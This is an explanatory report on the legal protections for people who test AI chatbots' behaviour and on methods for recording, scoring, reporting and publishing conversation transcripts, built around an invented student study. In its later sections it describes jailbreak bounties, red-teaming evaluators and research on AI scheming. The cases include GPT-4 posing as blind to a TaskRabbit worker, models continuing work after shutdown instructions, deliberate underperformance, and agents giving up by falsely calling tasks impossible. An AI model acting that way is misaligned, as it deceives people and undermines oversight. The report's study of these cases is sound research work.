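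The framework contains no explicit promise about accounts. Its exemption from restrictive terms might help a researcher argue that they had not breached the contract, but Anthropic's consumer terms let the company suspend access at any time, even without a breach.

#### Who has adopted it

No major AI provider is known to have adopted the framework, which is voluntary. A company turns it on in its programme settings and displays a badge, after which only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. Adopting the framework doesn't change which systems the programme covers, so a researcher who sees the badge should still check that the programme covers the model.

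HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic among the organisations that use its services, which readers could easily mistake for a sign that Anthropic had adopted the AI safe harbour. HackerOne's record of the 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's bug-bounty policy shows no AI safe harbour. Anthropic's older disclosure programme, now closed to new reports (Anthropic, 2026), had the Gold Standard protection for security research but no AI safe harbour either. OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, a competing service. CyberScoop asked both companies for comment and had heard from neither when it published.

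### What the companies' own policies cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all invite reports about their models' behaviour, but inviting reports does not commit a company to protecting the people who look for problems. Of the three, only OpenAI is known to have extended its safe harbour to this research.

#### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's bounty rules in July 2024, reports of jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), harmful replies and invented answers earned no reward and had to be submitted through a separate form. OpenAI still promised safe-harbour protection for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy", so a study could be protected even if it was ineligible for a reward.

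OpenAI's rules also authorised testing that complied with them, and they took precedence over its other agreements where the two conflicted. A researcher could cite this in response to a claim based on OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards. In return, researchers had to use only their own accounts, avoid disrupting the service, and keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release. OpenAI aimed to do so within 90 days but didn't promise to.

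In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not qualify as security flaws. It mainly covers AI agents, but it also accepts reports of model replies that reveal proprietary information about hidden reasoning. OpenAI warned users in 2024 for asking about that reasoning, but it could now pay a researcher who reports such a reply.

The programme excludes jailbreaks. It also excludes breaches of OpenAI's content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. It may accept other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. Statistical findings fit these criteria poorly. For one kind of attack on agents, OpenAI requires the behaviour to occur at least 50% of the time. If the student found dangerous advice in 40 of 2,000 conversations, the rate would be 2%, and nobody could point to a single line of code for OpenAI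 to change.

Researchers don't need a reward to be protected. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the new programme follows the security bounty's rules, with additions. This suggests that OpenAI's promise about model research still applies, unless OpenAI has since rewritten it.

(A researcher who reads only OpenAI's policy on numbering software vulnerabilities might conclude the opposite. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from that policy, but the policy decides which flaws receive a public reference number and has no bearing on who may be sued.)

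#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers ordinary security flaws, such as a badly configured server. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of model replies. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks and safety problems at a separate email address, but its safe harbour applies to research done in accordance with the policy, so excluded research would be hard to bring under it.

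The promise is also weak for the people it does cover. Anthropic promises not to take legal action if the researcher acted in good faith "in our sole determination", and makes no commitment about accounts. Its bug-bounty policy of May 2026 has the same wording, more than two years after Longpre and colleagues objected to the clause. The policy is hosted on the platform of a company that advises against such clauses.

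Security researchers also have to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but the policy sets no deadline. Someone studying a model's replies can argue that the policy doesn't restrict when they publish, because it excludes their work.

Anthropic does authorise one kind of behavioural testing, through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that works across many prompts, if it extracts detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants receive free access to a version of the model for this purpose, and this access meets the usage policy's requirement of prior authorisation.

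Participants in Anthropic's programme also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose details of the models and safeguards they tested, or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's biology bounty also requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Confidentiality is easy to justify when a transcript might help someone make a weapon, but a researcher who wants to publish transcripts gains little from a programme that forbids it. Neither programme would accept a study of advice to teenagers.

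#### Google

The 2024 review found no safe harbour at Google. In October 2025 Google opened a bounty for its AI products, which pays for security flaws such as an attack that makes Gemini reveal another person's data. Google directs people who find jailbreaks or harmful replies to the feedback tools inside its products. It has no known promise to protect research on model behaviour, so researchers who report a reply have no assurance about how Google will treat the account that produced it.

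### The European Union's code of practice

The strongest promise about suspension comes from Europe. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

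Companies that sign this chapter of the code agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their models after release. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. Technical retaliation most naturally means suspending or throttling an account.

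The protection has five conditions. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission. They must not intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across any, they must collect only what they need and delete it as soon as the law allows. They must not use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

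The code limits the delay allowed under that last condition, which a company could otherwise easily use to bury a report. A company can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the systemic risk. That is about six weeks, roughly half the period that OpenAI aims for. Signatories also agree not to train models on evaluators' tests without express permission.

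By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek was not on the list of signatories.

Most independent researchers will get no direct benefit from the promise. It protects the external evaluators to whom the code requires companies to give access, and a customer who opens an ordinary account has not applied to become one. The chapter is also mainly about very large dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation, so a company could say that dangerous dieting advice is a serious problem but outside the chapter's purpose.

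Enforcement is also uncertain, and no public case has tested the promise. The European Commission has been able to fine providers under the relevant part of the Act since August 2026, and it can take a company's compliance with the code into account. An evaluator who lost access would probably have to complain to the Commission's AI Office, because the code doesn't clearly give individuals a claim of their own.

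### Proposals in Congress

In their June 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues argued that voluntary promises would not be enough. Several companies had told them that they would not change their policies until the government required it. Leading AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but Klyman and colleagues thought few had kept the pledge.

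The memo recommended that Congress extend the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to AI services such as OpenAI's API, which section 9 of the bill probably did not cover. That section would have created a safe harbour for research on social media, including automated collection and the use of research accounts. The student's study uses similar methods. The Senate bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

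The memo also included draft text for the annual defence bill. Congress had already told the Defense Department to create a bug bounty for the AI models it was bringing into its operations, but only for security flaws. The draft would have added "unsafe model behaviors". This would have given researchers a reason to look for such behaviour, but the draft didn't bar providers from suing them or closing their accounts. Congress is not known to have adopted the draft.

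No federal statute protects research on the behaviour of AI models, and no bill now before Congress is known to offer a safe harbour for it. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. In 2024 the Register of Copyrights refused a narrower protection, an exemption from section 1201. Klyman and colleagues had already pointed out that such an exemption would leave researchers exposed to the CFAA.

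### The protections compared

| Protection | Who is bound | Conduct covered | Suspension covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department charging policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutors, until the department changes it | Good-faith security research | No |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour, 2026 | Companies that adopt it; no major AI provider known | Good-faith research on AI systems, including model behaviour | No stated promise |
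| OpenAI's bounty rules, 2024 wording | OpenAI | Security research and research on "model issues", if the researcher follows the rules | No promise known |
| Anthropic's disclosure and bug-bounty policies | Anthropic, which alone judges good faith | Security flaws; model content excluded | No |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Anthropic and accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Testing authorised, but no general promise |
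| Google's AI bounty | Google | Flaws with a security effect | No promise known |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signatories to the safety chapter | Testing and publication by independent external evaluators | Yes, as "technical retaliation" |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Nobody; the bill lapsed | Social media research | No; it dealt with legal liability |

### The invented case under these protections

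The student's position depends mainly on which chatbot they test. With ChatGPT, the student could rely on OpenAI's promise about model research, assuming OpenAI has kept the wording. They would have to send the harmful replies to OpenAI and might have to wait about three months before publishing the transcripts. If they published everything on the day the study ended, they could lose the promise's protection. OpenAI could still close the account even if the student followed every rule.

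The student would have no safe harbour for this study with Claude, because Anthropic's policy excludes it. The student could email the worst replies to Anthropic, which might well welcome them, but the research would still be excluded. The student would be in much the same position with Gemini.

Even if the student lived in Paris, they would come under the EU code only after applying to a signatory as an external evaluator and persuading it that advice to teenagers was a systemic risk. HackerOne's framework would cover the subject of the study better than any of the other legal promises, but it would apply to the chatbot only if the provider adopted it.

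The technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed would have helped most. The student could have registered the plan beforehand, including the false age and the questions about self-harm. When the provider's systems flagged the account, the provider's staff could have compared the conversations with the plan and left the account open. A blogger running the same study without a university would have had no institution to name on the form.

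## Norms for gathering, reporting and publishing transcripts

Researchers can rely more easily on a promise to protect good-faith research if they can show how they worked. Health researchers, software engineers, security specialists and government institutes have each written some of the rules for transcript studies, but journalists and campaign groups don't have to follow any of them. The main disputes are about how much one striking conversation can prove and how long a researcher should wait before publishing it.

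### Keeping the record

The record starts before the first prompt, with a dated note of the study's purpose. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to settle the purpose of an analysis first. For the student in the invented case, this might be a single question, such as how often the chatbot refers a distressed 15-year-old to outside help. The note could also help if the student has to send abusive messages, since Anthropic's cruelty rule depends partly on whether the messages were "needless".

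A student should record enough about each conversation for someone else to repeat it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to always report the model's name, its version and the date of the study, along with any settings they can see. In medicine, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is a guideline for studies of chatbots' health advice. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, CHART covers how researchers identified the model, developed and sent their prompts, archived the replies and dealt with harmful ones.

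| What to record | Why it matters | If the provider hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | One product name can cover several models over time | Give the displayed name, subscription and route |
| Date of each run | Providers change models without notice | Always available |
| Sampling settings | They affect how much replies vary | State that they are unknown |
| Full inputs, including earlier turns and files | A reply depends on all the text before it | Save everything visible and note the hidden system prompt |
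| Country, language and account type | The product may differ between users | Always available |
| Every attempt, including discarded ones | Nobody can calculate a rate without the total | Always available |

*Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* shows how to handle a chat product that hides its model. It gives the visible product name, the subscription and the date, 1 May 2026, without guessing which model was used. This is honest, but a later researcher still can't tell whether they are testing the same model.

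A model's full input can include text that the researcher didn't write. In AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, error messages contained a folder path with the word "benchmark", a clue that the task was a test. Dubois and colleagues note that this was noticed only later. Anyone who had saved only the prompts and final answers would have missed it.

Researchers follow these norms unevenly. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* follows the CHART reporting guideline, but cites an earlier review of health-advice chatbots that found wide differences in how papers reported versions, dates, settings and prompts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that choices about test prompts in red teaming are "rarely documented, contested, or made transparent". Recording a date is easy, but disclosing the number of attempts is harder because it can make a striking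 result look less impressive.

### Three bad replies in 200 runs

Suppose the student runs one scenario 200 times, each time in a new conversation. The invented teenager mentions skipping meals, and in three runs the chatbot offers to help her hide this from her parents.

The student could publish one of those three transcripts under the headline "Chatbot helps teenager hide skipped meals". The transcript would be genuine and the headline would be true, but readers couldn't tell whether this happens every time or once in a thousand conversations, and many would assume it was typical.

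The student could instead write: "The chatbot offered to help hide skipped meals in 3 of 200 runs of this scenario (1.5%; 95% confidence interval 0.5% to 4.3%)." The interval allows for chance, since another 200 runs might easily produce one bad reply or five even if the model stayed the same. If many researchers repeated the study and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

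The simplest textbook formula takes the observed rate, p, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs. Here it gives −0.2% to 3.2%, and a rate can't be negative. The Wilson method works better for rare events:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.015, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the midpoint is 2.4% and the margin is 1.9 percentage points, which gives the interval in the student's sentence.

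A sceptic can also use a reported rate to work out how many times to try the scenario. If the true rate is 1.5%, someone who tries it 20 times has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.985^20 ≈ 0.74). They would need about 200 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply. A provider's announcement that it couldn't reproduce the transcript in a few tries is therefore weak evidence against it.

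The student can use the same arithmetic to check whether an apparent change could be due to chance. Suppose they repeat the test after an update and get eight bad replies in 200. The rate seems to have more than doubled, but if the update had changed nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 22% of the time.

Researchers should report a confidence interval even when the count is zero. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* reports that five models, each asked 20 questions, refused none. By the Wilson method, zero refusals in 20 questions is compatible with a refusal rate as high as 16% on questions of that kind.

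However, the interval accounts only for chance. The student's 1.5% comes from one scenario, tested through one route over a short period, so it is not the share of teenagers who would get such advice. It also depends on the student having classified all 200 replies correctly.

### Deciding which replies are harmful

How a red-teaming study defines harm can matter more than luck. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. Only five had developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let their automated evaluator decide what counted as harmful.

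The team then applied eight of these evaluators to the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. Depending on the evaluator, the share of successful attacks on a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the authors read all the replies and put it at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. (This was one person's judgement, which the team treats as a reference point and not as the truth.)

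The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer. One classifier found more successful attacks on Llama 2 (4.4%) than on Llama 3 (1.9%), partly because it missed much of the fake news that Llama 3 had written. Another found more on Llama 3 (7.7%) than on Llama 2 (3.5%), but it had flagged many replies in which the model mentioned bombs while refusing to help build one.

The success rate also depended on the threshold. When a model graded harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if grades of 3 and above counted as successful, and 1.3% if only the top grade did.

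Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition, check the evaluator against a small sample labelled by people, and publish the evaluator's prompt, version and threshold. The student would have to decide, for example, whether a reply counts as harmful if it describes a dangerous diet in order to warn against it.

### What one transcript can prove

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025), written by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised research on AI "scheming" for relying on striking examples. It defined scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals" and compared the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

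The ape research began with exciting anecdotes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers recorded such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and his trainers. Videos showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was just a repeated demand for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results.

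Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in scheming research, including too few control conditions and a vague idea of what would count as scheming. Their best example of a misleading anecdote comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which described the model posing as a blind person to get a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

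Control conditions also matter. In some studies, researchers tell a model to complete a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down, and the model sometimes keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless story, where the model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. If the model wavered just as often over desserts, the shutdown transcripts would be much weaker evidence that it was trying to survive.

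They accept that anecdotes can illustrate a behaviour, but want researchers to also report how often it occurred and under what circumstances. This is clearly right for claims about frequency, but less convincing as a general rule, because some claims need only one example. If a provider said that its chatbot *never* helped minors hide an eating disorder, any one of the student's three transcripts would refute it, despite the 197 good replies. Red teamers can also learn something important from a single failure without knowing how common it is.

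A single transcript can also prove an ability if luck is not a plausible explanation. A long, correct mathematical proof shows that a model can write one, whereas a right answer picked from four options may be a guess. The reader still needs the full inputs. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers had instructed it to. This shows that the model can underperform on request, which is much less worrying than underperforming unprompted.

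Summerfield and colleagues reply that a lone example may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out might be cheating or might have misjudged it, and only a pattern of wrong calls would show which. This is a good argument against inferring a motive from one transcript, but a provider deciding whether to fix a dangerous reply may not need to know the motive.

They also dislike words such as "pretending", which one paper on AI deception used 137 times. This complaint is harder to satisfy, because deception means trying to make someone believe what you think is false, and nobody can study it without attributing something like beliefs to the model. A researcher can at least separate observation from interpretation, for example by reporting from the transcript that a model denied making a trade, and presenting the claim that it lied to protect itself as a hypothesis.

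### Transcripts too long to read

Counting how often a behaviour occurs across repeated runs is more practical when the transcripts are short. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed a single run in which an AI agent tried to write a machine-learning paper. The agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and together they generated about 13 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Few teams could afford to repeat such a run 200 times, so conclusions about long tasks are especially at risk of resting on what Pilditch and colleagues call "isolated qualitative anecdotes".

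Researchers increasingly use a second model to read transcripts. Dubois and colleagues, some of them from the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR, explain how to do this without trusting the second model blindly. To find out why models had scored unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges, they read some transcripts by hand and noticed models refusing or giving up. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of these cases, so they defined four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and had a model sort the transcripts.

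They then compared its answers with labels that a researcher had assigned by hand, and the two matched on 99% of 400 samples. While checking the results, they also found models that gave up on a challenge by claiming it was impossible, and they widened their definition of indirect refusal to include this behavior. When a scanner only flags suspicious transcripts, they advise also reading some of the unflagged ones to find out what it misses.

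Even a careful procedure leaves analysts with many choices, such as which model does the reading and whether it judges single replies or whole conversations. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a series of reasonable choices can add up to a result nobody can reproduce. They recommend keeping the original transcripts, the selection of runs, the judging settings, the analysis code and the results. They also warn that several judges can agree and still be wrong.

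These methods are new. Dubois and colleagues admit that much of what they know comes from informal experiments and "anecdotal experience", although they advise researchers in their guide to avoid relying on anecdotes.

### Reporting a flaw to the provider

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, modelled on software security. The proposal included a standard flaw report, rules of engagement for testers, and a coordination centre to pass reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting form that draws on this work. The paper defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows an undesirable effect in breach of a stated or implied policy. A tendency to give teenagers bad advice qualifies, even if no attacker is involved and nobody has yet been harmed.

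The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The core of the report identifies the system, describes and classifies the flaw, and gives its impact and the time. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce it, supporting statistics, the policy it violates, the reporter's plans to publish, and session identifiers that help the provider find the conversation in its logs. The student could report the 3 in 200 under statistics and attach the three transcripts as evidence.

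Rules of engagement set out what testers may do and what counts as good faith. The 2024 safe-harbour proposal included the obvious rules for transcript research, such as not disrupting the service or exposing other people's data. A provider that published such rules would give researchers clearer guidance than a general ban on bypassing safeguards does.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute reports by tag. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to every report on cybersecurity. FLARE-AI already does some of this by letting a researcher send one report to several developers, databases and security bodies. The researcher can also download the report without sending it to anyone.

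Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Developers said they needed the model version, the route and the user's location to fix a problem, but most forms had no fields for these, only one for the model's name.

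OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on FLARE-AI's design. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

#### Why software deadlines fit badly

A 90-day deadline like the one Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI makes sense when one company can fix the flaw, both sides can tell when it is fixed, and secrecy protects users in the meantime.

A tendency may never be completely fixed. Longpre and colleagues point out that models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states. If the provider retrained its chatbot and the student's rate fell from 1.5% to 0.5%, the company might call the problem solved, but a parent might disagree. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require roughly 1,500 runs of each version, and the old version may no longer be available.

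Many models can share the same tendency. If ten chatbots gave the same bad advice, the student would have ten companies to notify and perhaps ten deadlines to negotiate. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so telling one company would probably not alert the rest. If the student waited for the slowest company before publishing, users of all ten chatbots would remain uninformed in the meantime.

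Secrecy makes sense for a new method of extracting weapons instructions, which criminals could use as soon as they read it. Bad advice is different because the chatbot gives it to people who aren't trying to attack anything. Withholding a report of such advice for ninety days would not help a teenager with an eating disorder, but a warning could help the teenager's parents.

No agreed deadline covers such cases. A reasonable approach would be to notify every affected provider on the same day, publish the pattern and its rate a few weeks later, and keep back only the details that could help someone do harm for longer. The EU code's limit of 30 business days is closer to that timeline than the 90 days common in software.

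### Full logs, excerpts and redactions

Complete transcripts let readers check the researcher's selection and scoring. Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming but credit the researchers with high standards for releasing data and code. Wan and colleagues plan to release all the models' replies, the evaluators' judgements and the human labels, for research use and with a content warning. Their test prompts and models were already public, so the release probably adds little danger.

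Mock and colleagues withheld their full transcripts because of what some of them contained, and the student's might raise the same problem. The student could still publish the scores for all 200 runs, a random sample of the conversations, and the three bad ones with any dangerous instructions removed. A note such as "four sentences of dieting instructions removed" would show readers where text was cut and how much. An unmarked cut looks like tampering if anyone discovers it. A useful test for what to remove, taken from the Tumbler Ridge ruling, is whether the text might help someone commit violence, not whether it is disturbing.

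Some material, such as child sexual abuse material, should not be published or sent to the provider. Possessing it can be a crime whatever the reason, and this can include synthetic images. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned people about this. FLARE-AI blocks reports of such material and directs the user to the appropriate authorities.

Publishing every prompt makes it easier for a company to train a later model on them, so keeping a few scenarios private gives the next researcher a fairer test.

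### Conversations with real users

Real users' conversations need more care than the student's invented ones, even where privacy law would allow publication. Dubois and colleagues advise finding out whether users knew they were being recorded, and removing sensitive or identifying information before analysis. WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, offered free access to people who agreed in advance to share their chats.

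The user's consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the conversation. Deleting their names may not protect them, since a rare illness, a job and a small town can together identify someone. Researchers can replace these details with vaguer ones, such as "a town in the north". This alters the text the model was answering, so they should mark the change and store the original securely. If the user shared the chat online, someone may be able to find the rest of it by searching for even a short exact quotation. Researchers can often report a paraphrase or a count instead.

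### Funding, permission and terms

Readers also need to know who paid for a study and whether a provider saw it before publication. Journals usually ask authors to declare funding and competing interests, but bloggers can decide what to mention. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues disclose that one of their two lead authors did the research during an internship at IBM, which develops language models. Free API credits should be disclosed for the same reason. If a provider reviewed the text, the authors should state what it could change and whether it did, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

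Ethics statements tend to be about people. The inflammatory bowel disease study mentioned above states that it used publicly available AI systems, enrolled no human participants and collected no identifiable private data. *Comparing Five Generative AI Chatbots’ Answers to LLM-Generated Clinical Questions* reports that an ethics board decided the work was not research on human subjects. Wan and colleagues write that they used publicly available models and tools and proposed no new attacks.

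Neither Wan and colleagues' statement nor the one in the bowel disease study discusses providers' terms. A model can be "publicly available", in that anyone can get access, and still have terms that forbid the planned test. Some researchers are more open about this. Wang and colleagues warned that a platform's terms may restrict automation, and Feffer and colleagues reported that companies had not answered their requests for permission. It is unclear how common such disclosures are across the field.

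The student could cover the subject in a few sentences by naming the terms in force, explaining why the study needed a script, and stating whether the provider had agreed to it. Readers would then know where the student stood under those terms. Some authors leave this information out, perhaps because the provider's lawyers could read it too.
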